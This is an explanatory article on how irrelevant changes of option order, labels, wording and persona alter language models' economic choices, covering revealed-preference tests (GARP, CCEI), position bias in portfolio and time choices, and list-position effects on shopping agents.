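# How irrelevant changes of prompt, persona and format alter the economic choices of language models

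## What a coherent chooser does and how language models are tested

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. People now use language models for economic decisions, such as which fund to buy, how to split a payment or which product to order. Economists study these decisions much as they study those of human subjects. They give a model a series of small choices and check whether one set of preferences could explain all its answers. The answers often change when an experimenter alters only the order of the options, the wording, the answer format or the character that the prompt (the text the model receives) assigns to the model. A result from a single prompt may therefore not hold in other contexts where people use the same model.

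*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) illustrates the task with a choice between two portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% a year and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns scatter, of 10%. Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The chooser replies with one letter. Neither reply is wrong, since some investors care more about safety than others. If the order is then swapped, so that the 12% portfolio comes first and is labelled A, an investor who answered B before should now answer A. An investor who answers A both times has chosen the safer portfolio once and the riskier one once, even though the returns and risks did not change.

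Such an investor violates invariance, the requirement that a choice stay the same when only the presentation of the options changes. Someone who likes the two portfolios equally may pick either without violating invariance, but how often they pick each one should not depend on its letter.

A preference is a ranking of options by how much the chooser wants them. A utility function assigns each option a number, which is higher for options the chooser ranks higher. Risk aversion is a willingness to give up some expected return for less uncertainty. Discounting means valuing a sum less the later it arrives, and a social preference is the weight a chooser gives to what other people receive. Buchanan and Foster express risk aversion in the formula V = μ − βR, where V is utility, μ is the expected return in percent and R is the average squared return, equal to μ² plus the square of the standard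 deviation. R is 125 for the safe portfolio and 544 for the risky one. A chooser with β below 7/419, or about 0.017, takes the risky portfolio, and a chooser with a higher β takes the safe one, regardless of which portfolio is labeled A and which B.

### GARP and the CCEI

Swapping labels tests whether an agent makes the same choice when only the labels change. To test whether different choices are consistent with one another, economists use budgets. An agent has an income, faces prices for two or more goods and buys a bundle. If the agent buys bundle x when bundle y was affordable, the purchase reveals that the agent likes x at least as much as y, and strictly more if buying y would have left some income unspent.

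Suppose two goods cost 1 and 2, and an agent with an income of 100 buys 20 units of the first and 40 of the second. When the prices change to 2 and 1, the agent spends the same income on 40 units of the first and 20 of the second. At the original prices, the bundle (40, 20) would have cost 40 + 2 × 20 = 80, so the agent could afford it but chose (20, 40). At the new prices, (20, 40) would have cost 80, but the agent chose (40, 20). These choices are inconsistent because no utility function can rank each bundle above the other. If the agent had bought (40, 30) at the original prices and (30, 40) at the new ones, the choices would be consistent, because each bundle would have cost 110, more than the agent's income, at the prices where the agent bought the other.

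The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this sort, including those that run through a chain of purchases. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, then x must have cost at least as much as y at the prices where the agent bought y. Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function would produce all of them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a language model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data can reject utility maximization. The theorem doesn't otherwise restrict the utility function, so a simple rule such as "spend half the budget on each good" passes.

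Human choosers often fail the strict test. Aguiar and Kashaev, in *GARP-EFM* (2026), found that only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied GARP over 50 budgets. Researchers therefore prefer a graded score, most often the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To compute it, they shrink every budget by a common factor e and count x as revealed preferred to y only if y cost no more than e times the money spent on x. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example above, e = 0.8 cuts each budget to 80. The rejected bundle then costs exactly 80, so neither preference is strict and GARP holds. At any e above 0.8 the contradiction returns, so the CCEI is 0.8.

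The safer reading of such a score is that, for some utility function, the agent could never have done better than the chosen bundle with less than 80% of the money it spent. Many studies instead read the score as 20% of income wasted. That happens to fit the example, where buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 160 in total instead of 200. But *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives another pair of purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 where the same exchange would save 35%.

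A perfect GARP score also doesn't show that the chooser made its choices by reasoning. Biologists have applied GARP to the food choices of a nematode, and *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* distinguishes the "technical rationality" of consistent choice from rationality in the sense of logical thought.

### The 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They instructed the model to act as a human decision maker and had it make 25 decisions, each dividing 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. In the risk domain, the goods were two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances for each. In the time domain, they were money today and money in a month. In the social domain, they were money for the chooser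 and money for a randomly matched stranger, and in the food domain, they were meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set of 25 decisions 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample.

GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than the human subjects in all four domains. In each domain, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP fully. Random choices would rarely pass this test, since 99.9% of simulated choosers who divided their points at random violated the axiom. The model also bought less of a good as its relative price rose, and did so more regularly than people.

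Chen and colleagues then changed how the task was presented. In one variation, they kept the budgets the same but stated the prices the other way round, so that "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "1.25 points return 1 dollar". In another, the model chose from a list of 11 bundles on the same budget line instead of dividing the points freely. The mean CCEI fell in every domain.

| Domain | People, original task | GPT-3.5, original task | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, list of 11 |
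|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With reversed prices, the model barely responded to price in the risk and time domains. In the social domain its response changed sign, and it tended to give more money to whichever person it cost more to pay. Human subjects also became less consistent under both variations, but by a smaller amount. Part of the model's drop in consistency with the 11 bundles could be mechanical, because a chooser with a well-behaved utility function can violate GARP when the list leaves out the bundle it would have picked. People faced the same restriction and their consistency dropped less, which suggests that this explains only part of the model's drop.

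Giving the model a demographic persona changed neither the CCEI nor the estimated preferences. Chen and colleagues told it to decide as a woman or a man, a young child or an elderly person, someone with a primary or a college education, and an Asian or African American person. They suspected that the model was sensitive to format because phrases like "50-50 split" are common in the training text and unusual ways of stating prices are rare, but they did not test this.

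GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its scores are a poor guide to current models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites a finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, hardly react to whether a prompt describes outcomes as gains or as losses. Later experiments on discrete answers also complicate the interpretation of the 2023 results. The 2023 study's design is still useful because it presented the same budgets to the same model in more than one form.

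### Consistency within a prompt and agreement between prompts

Researchers compute the CCEI from choices made under one prompt, so a model can score perfectly even if its preferences change with the wording. Suppose a model always spends 10% of its budget on the first good and 90% on the second under one wording, and does the reverse under another. Its CCEI is exactly 1 under each wording, although the two sets of choices express opposite preferences. A researcher who ran only one of the prompts would report a perfectly rational model with a strong preference for one of the goods.

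The conflict appears when the choices are pooled. With an income of 100, the model chooses the bundle (10, 45) under the first wording at prices of 1 and 2, and (45, 10) under the second at prices of 2 and 1. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for 65, so the pair has a CCEI of 0.65. Echenique uses the same construction to describe unstable preferences in people, with the example of a shopper who alternates between a Dr Jekyll and a Mr Hyde, each with a well-behaved utility function.

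Even the pooled score is a rough measure of disagreement. In one of Echenique's examples, Bob switches between his two selves every period and Alice follows the same self in nine periods out of ten, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. To tell whether two prompts elicit the same preferences, a researcher has to compare the choices or the preferences estimated from them, as Chen and colleagues did for their demographic personas. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats revealed-preference tests as diagnostics of a trained system and warns against reading them as evidence of a stable utility function.

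### Tokens, temperature and repeated sampling

Two answers can also differ by chance. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. For every token i that could come next, the model computes a score uᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The parameter τ is the temperature. Raising it evens out the probabilities, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. When the prompt requires a one-letter answer, the logarithm of P(A)/P(B) equals (u_A − u_B)/τ. This log-odds gap measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. Researchers can read the logits directly from models whose developers publish the weights. For most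 commercial models, they have to ask the same question many times and count the answers, which is called repeated sampling.

Repeating a prompt reduces only the error due to chance. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model favours the risky portfolio by 0.5 in log-odds on its merits, and favours whichever option is labelled A by 1.5. When the risky portfolio is labelled A, its total advantage is 2.0 and the model picks it 88% of the time. When the labels are swapped, the safe portfolio has an advantage of 1.0 and the model picks the risky one only 27% of the time. A hundred repetitions under each labelling would estimate each figure to within several percentage points, and ten thousand would estimate it more precisely, but no number of repetitions under one labelling would reveal the figure for the other.

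Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's choices look more reliable than they are. The model in this example would then answer A on every run under both labellings, so each experiment would appear perfectly reliable even though the two contradicted each other. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the CCEI stayed about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. This shows that random draws did little to reduce consistency under that prompt, but not how consistent the choices would be under another.

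### Three kinds of prompt change

Not every shift between prompts is a fault. Whether it is depends on what a chooser with fixed preferences could learn from the change.

The order of the options and the letters or numbers that label them carry no information about returns, prices or what anyone wants, so no coherent agent should react to them. If a model's choices differ systematically when only the order or labels change, they violate invariance, and the size of the difference directly measures how much the presentation contributed to the choice.

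Other changes may carry information. A new wording can hint at what the speaker expects, and a surrounding task can indicate whose money is at stake and what it is for. A coherent agent may choose different portfolios for a pension and a game. Researchers therefore have to judge whether the facts stayed the same. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that research on language models has often mixed framing that preserves the facts with persuasion or changes in the facts themselves. To separate them, Andrews proposes writing the formal problem first, generating several descriptions of it, and counting any inconsistency between the answers as a violation. Research on human framing effects shows that people fail this test too, so a failure does not by itself distinguish models from people.

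The remaining kind is an instruction to behave differently. If a prompt tells the model to choose as a risk-seeking investor, a model that follows the instruction will take more risk, so the absence of a shift would be the failure. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, since it is unclear that answers given in different roles should agree.

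In the 2023 experiment, reversing the prices changed the wording but left every budget as it was, so an agent able to divide had no reason to choose differently. Limiting the choice to a list of 11 bundles removed some options, so even a coherent agent's choices could differ slightly. The demographic personas are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues took the unchanged scores as reassurance that the model treats groups alike, but "act as a young child decision maker" can also be read as an instruction to imitate a child, in which case the model did not follow it.

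## Option order and labels in choices over risk and time

### A choice rule with a position term

When a prompt allows only two answers, the softmax formula depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose this difference has two sources: how much more the model values one option than the other, and which option comes first. The probability that the model picks A, the first option, is then

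P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(κΔV + α)/τ))

ΔV is the utility of A minus the utility of B. The scale κ converts utility into log-odds, so a model with a large κ reacts sharply to small differences in utility. The position term α is the advantage of being listed first, and it is negative in a model that favours the second option. τ is again the temperature. Buchanan and Foster base their measurements on this rule.

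Suppose a model with α = 1 and τ = 1 chooses between two options that differ by κΔV = 0.5. When the better option comes first, its log-odds are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the model picks it 82% of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the model picks it 38% of the time. If the options differ by κΔV = 4, the log-odds are 5 and 3, and the model picks the better option 99% and 95% of the time. Position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but that shift has little effect on a probability close to 1. An experimenter who tested only the second pair would conclude that order hardly affects this model's choices.

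### The mirrored correction

Counterbalancing means presenting every choice in both orders. Let Δu be the log-odds gap between the first and second answers in the original order, and Δu′ the same gap after the two options have swapped places. At a temperature of 1,

Δu = κΔV + α

Δu′ = −κΔV + α

Swapping the options reverses the sign of the utility difference but doesn't change the advantage of coming first. Half of Δu − Δu′ is therefore κΔV, and half of Δu + Δu′ is α. In the first example, Δu is 1.5 and Δu′ is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Half the difference is 0.5, the true strength of preference, and half the sum is 1, the position term.

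The correction works on log-odds, and averaging the choices themselves gives a different answer. In the example, the average of 82% and 38% is 60%, close to the 62% that a model without position bias would show. But if α were 3, the model would pick the better option 97% of the time in one order and 8% in the other, for an average of 52%. At temperature 0, the average would be exactly 50%. Counterbalancing stops the bias from favouring either option, but makes the model look closer to indifferent than it is. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), which uses a similar model of hidden scores with a position bonus, concludes that averaging over orders once works only when a model is sufficiently certain of its choice.

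Studies of patience often counterbalance the order of the options. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose between money now and more money later, repeating each question 20 times and flipping the order in half of the repetitions. If a model chooses each sum 10 times, it may value the two equally, or it may pick the first option every time. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the researchers report the results for each order separately.

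### Place in the list and letter

Swapping two portfolios changes both their positions and their letters, so α combines any bias towards positions with any bias towards letters. Researchers first studied these biases in multiple-choice tests, where one answer is correct. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes two such studies from 2024. Zheng and colleagues found that bias towards particular letters outweighed any bias towards positions, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options lowered performance by 13% to 75%.

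A researcher can separate the two biases by also writing prompts in which the option labelled B comes first. Let π be the advantage of first place and λ the advantage of the letter A. With the usual labels, the first option has both advantages, so its position term is α = π + λ. With the letters reversed, the term is π − λ. Half the sum of the two terms is π, and half their difference is λ.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) independently randomized the position and letter of each answer in opinion surveys. On most questions, models favoured both the letter A and the first answer. The preference for the letter A tended to be stronger, particularly in models with fewer than a few billion parameters. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) suggests that position matters more than label. Models had to find one correct answer in a long list, and they still favoured early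 candidates when the numbering ran in reverse.

The evidence is thinner for economic choices. Buchanan and Foster replaced the labels A and B with randomly selected tokens and found no meaningful difference in their results, which suggests that position matters more than the letter A in their task. The mirrored correction removes both biases as long as each option takes both the other's position and its letter.

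### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster gave portfolio choices to twelve models that answered without extended reasoning. Seven had published weights, and the other five were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which the researchers tested mostly by repeated sampling. The portfolios came from a grid of 170 combinations of expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%).

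They ran six tests, each named after an axiom of choice theory. Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters. Reflexivity requires equal probabilities for two identical portfolios. Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that is worse on both counts (a dominated option). Transitivity requires a model that ranks x above y and y above z to rank x above z. For continuity, the researchers improved a portfolio in small steps, from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and checked whether the model's preference switched from the reference portfolio to the improved one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third, dominated by both, is added.

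Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness scores ranged from 0.758 to 1.000. The table gives the other three scores and the estimates of risk aversion β.

| Model | Identical options (reflexivity) | Dominated third option (independence) | Transitivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.983 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.957 | 0.003 |
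| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.968 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.994 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.986 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.857 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.000 | 0.007 |
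| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.987 | 0.004 |

Some scores are high and others low partly because of how the researchers built them. Monotonicity and transitivity depend only on which option the model favours. The scores for identical options and for independence depend on how far the log-odds move, through the formula 2/(1 + exp(|g|)), where g is the gap or shift that should be zero. A shift of 1 lowers the score to 0.54, even if the model's choice stays the same. Buchanan and Foster also computed the monotonicity and transitivity scores after applying the mirrored correction. Those scores therefore apply to a preference averaged over two orders, and a user who sends one prompt in one order may see more contradictions.

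The researchers say that the scores for identical options and for independence are strongly correlated, and suggest that the same sensitivity to position explains both. The scores in the table give this little support, since their correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 0.000 for identical options and 0.802 for independence, while Gemma 2's scores are nearly the reverse.

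Both scores depend on log-odds, so models whose log-odds respond weakly to everything also score better. Dividing a shift by κ converts it into percentage points of expected return. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best independence score in the group, 0.920, but its κ is only 0.039, so its shift equals about 4 points of return. Gemma 4 has the worst score, 0.122, but its shift equals just under 2 points because its κ is 1.482. The conversions reverse the two models' ranking, though they are rough because each score averages over many menus.

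### Risk aversion with position removed

All twelve estimates of β are positive, so every model gave up some expected return to reduce risk. They range from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B), a nearly fourfold spread. Suppose a model holds the 5% portfolio with a standard deviation of 10%, and the alternative has a standard deviation of 20%. To be equally attractive, the alternative needs an expected return of about 6% at the lowest β and about 9% at the highest.

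The choice between 5% and 12% at the start of the previous section had a threshold of β = 0.017. All twelve models have a β below this, so all should favour the riskier portfolio without the position term. But the position term can still change which portfolio a model favours. For Ministral, with fitted values of κ = 0.098 and α = 0.38, the rule predicts that it picks the riskier portfolio 65% of the time when that portfolio comes first and 46% when it comes second.

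The fourfold spread depends on the wording of the prompt. Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimation with two other wordings for the seven models with published weights. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both, and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s fell from 0.0091 to 0.0058 under one and 0.0002 under the other. Gemma 4's estimates varied much less, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

### When position bias has economic consequences

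Buchanan and Foster argue in their main text that the low scores for identical portfolios have no economic consequence, because the models follow position only when the two portfolios are exactly the same, and the investor then gets the same portfolio whichever letter the model picks. The choice of letter cannot matter when the portfolios are identical, but a test in their appendix conflicts with the claim that the models follow position only in that case.

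That test sorted pairs of portfolios into three groups: pairs in which one portfolio dominated the other, pairs in which one offered a higher return at higher risk, and pairs in which both had equal utility under the model's own fitted utility function. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model picked the same position both times, meaning that position determined the choice. Under the choice rule, this happens when the position term is larger than κΔV in absolute value.

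Position decided none of the 1,260 choices with a dominated option, 14% of the trade-offs, and 42% of the choices between portfolios of equal fitted utility. The corrected log-odds gaps averaged 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 in these three groups, so position mattered most where the preference was weakest. Even between portfolios of equal fitted utility, the models had some preference that did not come from position, but position often overrode it.

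| Model | α | α in points of return (α/κ) | Trade-offs decided by position | Equal-utility choices decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.38 | 2.2 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.30 | 1.0 | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | −0.57 | −0.4 | 4% | 36% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 3.9 | 9% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.72 | 2.9 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 4.5 | 14% | 38% |
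| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.59 | 3.6 | 15% | 59% |

The column α/κ gives an upper bound on how much a model can lose by choosing the worse portfolio because of its position. If a model always picks the option with the higher score, position can make it reject the better portfolio only when that portfolio's advantage is smaller than α/κ. For Gemma 4, the loss can't exceed the equivalent of 0.4 percentage points of return. For Llama 3.1 (8B), which treated identical portfolios most evenly, it can reach 4.5 points, nearly the whole return on the safe portfolio in the earlier example. The bound assumes that α is the same for every menu.

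The reply also measures the loss by the model's utility function, but the money belongs to someone else. A model with β = 0.005 is indifferent between a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and one with a return of 9.3% and a standard deviation of 30%, so it loses nothing by picking whichever comes first. But a retiree who can't afford large losses may care a great deal which one it picks, and so may the seller of the riskier fund, if the seller controls the order.

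Buchanan and Foster also asked four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The size of α grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 (8B) it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen 3 (8B) it changed sign, from 0.30 to −1.14. All four have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

### When position interacts with content

The choice rule treats α as a constant, but the data contradict this. If Qwen 3 (14B) had a position term of 1.38 everywhere, it would score 0.40 on identical portfolios. It scored 0.001, which requires a position term with a magnitude above 7. Gemma 4's estimate of −0.57 implies a score of 0.72, but it scored 0.000. In these models, position bias was evidently much stronger between identical portfolios than between different ones. Perhaps models also respond differently to a menu with two identical options because it is an unusual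 prompt.

The bias also varied among ordinary menus. Buchanan and Foster chose their menus to estimate β as precisely as possible, then compared them with random draws from the same grid. In Qwen 3 (8B), α was 0.30 on the chosen menus and averaged −0.99 over ten random draws, so the model appeared to favour the first option on the chosen menus and the second on the random ones. For the two Llama models and Ministral, α was nearly the same in both samples. Buchanan and Foster therefore describe α as an average that depends on which menus the experimenter includes.

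This variation does not by itself invalidate the mirrored correction, which compares two presentations of the same menu and requires only that α be the same in both orders. The variation is a bigger problem when a researcher estimates α on one set of menus and subtracts it on another. It also affects the estimates for the five commercial models, where a single intercept absorbs the average position effect across all menus.

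The correction fails when the advantage of first place depends on which option occupies it. Write α₁ for the advantage when the better option comes first and α₂ for the advantage when the worse one does. Half the difference between the two presentations is then

κΔV + (α₁ − α₂)/2

With κΔV = 0.5, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 2, the result is 0, and the model looks indifferent although it favours one option on its merits. This version of the rule has three unknowns, but two presentations provide only two numbers, so repeating the same two prompts cannot separate the unknowns.

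How much this distorts an estimate depends on the form of the interaction. Suppose a model gives the utility of the first option an extra weight w, so that it contributes (1 + w)κV. The correction then returns (1 + w/2)κΔV, which exaggerates the strength of preference but doesn't change the ranking, or β, because β is a ratio. If the extra weight applies only to the first option's return and not to its risk, the estimated β equals the true one divided by 1 + w/2. A weight of 0.5 would then make the model look 20% less risk averse than it is. Buchanan and Foster show that position bias varies between menus, but their tests can't show whether it also varies with which option comes first.

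### Order and labels in choices over time

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested how option order and labels affect choices between an early and a late payoff. The early option paid $20,000 in 6 months, and the late one paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in 10 years. Most prompts also told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon of 1 month to 50 years, while a tenth stated no horizon. Each of 30 models received 960 prompts, which varied in horizon, reward, order, labels and surrounding text.

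Order stability is the share of pairs in which the model chose the same payoff in both orders. A model that chose at random each time would score about 50%. A score near 0% means that the model almost always chose the same list position in both orders. Each figure in the table is based on 48 pairs.

| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
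| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 31% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

Several model families became much less stable at horizons of 1 to 5 years. Only the early payoff arrives in time at these horizons, so the options differ greatly in value for anyone who compares the dates. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nevertheless chose whichever option was listed first. The same model was perfectly stable at 6 months and 10 years, where the stated horizon exactly matches one of the payment dates. The choice rule depends on the utility difference that the model computes, so a plausible explanation is that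 a model that fails to work out which payoff meets the deadline may compute almost no difference to offset the position term.

With horizons of 1 to 5 years, the answers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 were almost fully predictable from the order of the options. The pooled figures hide this, because the model chose the late payoff in 47% to 53% of these prompts, which could be mistaken for uncertainty. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had selected this model for the rest of their study partly because its preference held up well under small changes of the prompt. That was true when the prompt stated no horizon, but not when it stated one of 1 to 5 years.

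A model's choices can be stable across option orders and still be wrong. Qwen3-4B, an earlier version run without its reasoning mode, gave the same answer in both orders in 83% of pairs at a 5-year horizon, but chose the payoff that would arrive too late in 92% of prompts.

The three Claude models almost always chose the early payoff at horizons below 10 years and the late one at 10 years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this as a simple cutoff rule rather than reasoning about deadlines. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the late payoff always arrived at 10 years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. Varying the payment date would distinguish them. The better evidence for a cutoff is that the two smaller Claude models began to choose according to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years.

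Labels had less effect than order. Replacing the letters a and b with x and y, with everything else fixed, left most models' answers nearly unchanged at the 6-month and 10-year horizons, but several model families became less stable between 1 and 5 years. The letters made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 even at these intermediate horizons, so its failure came from the order of the options.

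When the prompt stated no horizon, neither payoff was the correct choice, and some of the strongest order effects appeared in commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the late payoff in 100% of prompts when it came second and 23% when it came first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94% and 17%. Both models favoured the second option, whereas Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 favoured the first at horizons of 1 to 5 years.

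Sonnet's average of 55% suggests that it is nearly indifferent between the two payoffs. If one choice rule described all its answers, the two log-odds would be 2.75 and −1.59. The mirrored correction would then give a preference of 0.58 for the late payoff, equivalent to choosing it 64% of the time, and an advantage of 2.17 for second place. These values cannot be calculated for Haiku, because a share of 100% has no finite log-odds. More repetitions might produce a few exceptions and allow an estimate.

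## List position in purchases by shopping agents

A shopping agent is a language model that looks through products and buys one on a user's behalf. It usually compares many products at once, which differ in price, rating and brand as well as position on the page. To isolate the effect of position, researchers therefore build mock shops, shuffle all the products many times rather than just swapping two, and estimate how much each feature of a listing adds to the chance that the agent buys it.

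### The mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in such a shop in August 2025 and again in September. The page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person. It explained its reasoning, then put one product in the cart.

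The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. In each version they shuffled the products, multiplied every price by a random factor, changed the ratings and review counts at random, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" to random products. Because positions were random, the products in the top row were on average no better than those in the bottom row.

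They then fitted a conditional logit model, which extends the choice rule with a position term from two options to eight:

U = position + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(reviews) + labels + product

The softmax formula turns the eight values of U into purchase probabilities. The term "product" is a constant that captures whatever stayed the same about a listing, such as its brand and picture. Claude's weight on the rating was 4.913, so an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.49 to U and multiplies the odds of a purchase by 1.63. If Claude bought a product 10% of the time, this would raise the rate to 15%. Moving the same product from the bottom row to the top instead adds 1.224 to U, which would raise the rate from 10% to 27%.

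### Preferred positions by model and version

If all eight products were identical, an agent without position bias would pick the product in each position 12.5% of the time, but the fitted weights imply very different shares.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
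| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but the effect of the column differed between models. GPT-4.1 chose products in the top left corner far more often than those in any other position, while Claude chose them slightly less often than average.

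The same weights also give the price increase that would offset a better position. For Claude, the top row adds 1.224 to U, and multiplying the price by λ subtracts 1.623 × ln λ. The two cancel when λ = exp(1.224/1.623) = 2.13, so a seller who moved to the top row could charge 113% more without losing sales. The equivalent increase is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. The top row has the same effect as about 0.25 extra rating stars for Claude, 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini.

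The largest of these prices are extrapolations, because the random factors rarely doubled a price. The weights also predict choices poorly when products are nearly identical. In a separate test by Allouah and colleagues, eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude failed to choose the cheaper one in 0.5% of trials, whereas the fitted equation predicts about 87%. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude failed to choose it in 29% of trials, against a prediction of about 82%.

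List position appears to matter most when products differ in several ways and none is clearly best. This matches the portfolio experiments, where position determined the choice in some trade-offs but never when one option was dominated.

Preferred positions also changed between versions of one model. Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release while the paper was being written. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row (top-row weight −0.071), and the release favoured the top row (0.586). Gemini's top-row weight in the main experiment also rose from 0.344 in early August to 0.659 in late September, although the model's name stayed the same. The weights for Claude and GPT-4.1 barely changed over the same weeks.

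These models ran without extended reasoning, and all three are now old. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found smaller average effects when models chose among five hotels. Models recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was listed second rather than first, and 3.7 points less often when it was listed fifth. Most models showed almost no preference for any position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points, so the average describes few of the models well.

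Reasoning may explain part of the variation. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affected purchases mainly when models ran at lower reasoning effort. Every model that had tended to pass over the middle of the list did so less at higher effort. Buchanan and Foster found the opposite in small models, where the estimated effect of position grew when the models gave an explanation before choosing. But asking a small model for an explanation is different from raising the effort of a model trained to reason.

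### Telling the agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues tried to remove the bias by instructing the agent to ignore a product's position and judge only its title, price, ratings, reviews and labels. In another version, they also told the agent that the user was price sensitive. The table converts the September estimates into the price increase that a place in the top row would offset.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
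|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 105% | 97% | 40% |
| Ignore position | 80% | 75% | 23% |
| Ignore position, user is price sensitive | 11% | 7% | −3% |

Telling the models to ignore position probably helped a little but left most of the effect in place. Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant change in the position weights of Claude or GPT-4.1. But by their estimates, Claude's top-row weight fell from 1.250 to 1.039, more than three times the standard error of the difference, so that change appears to be significant.

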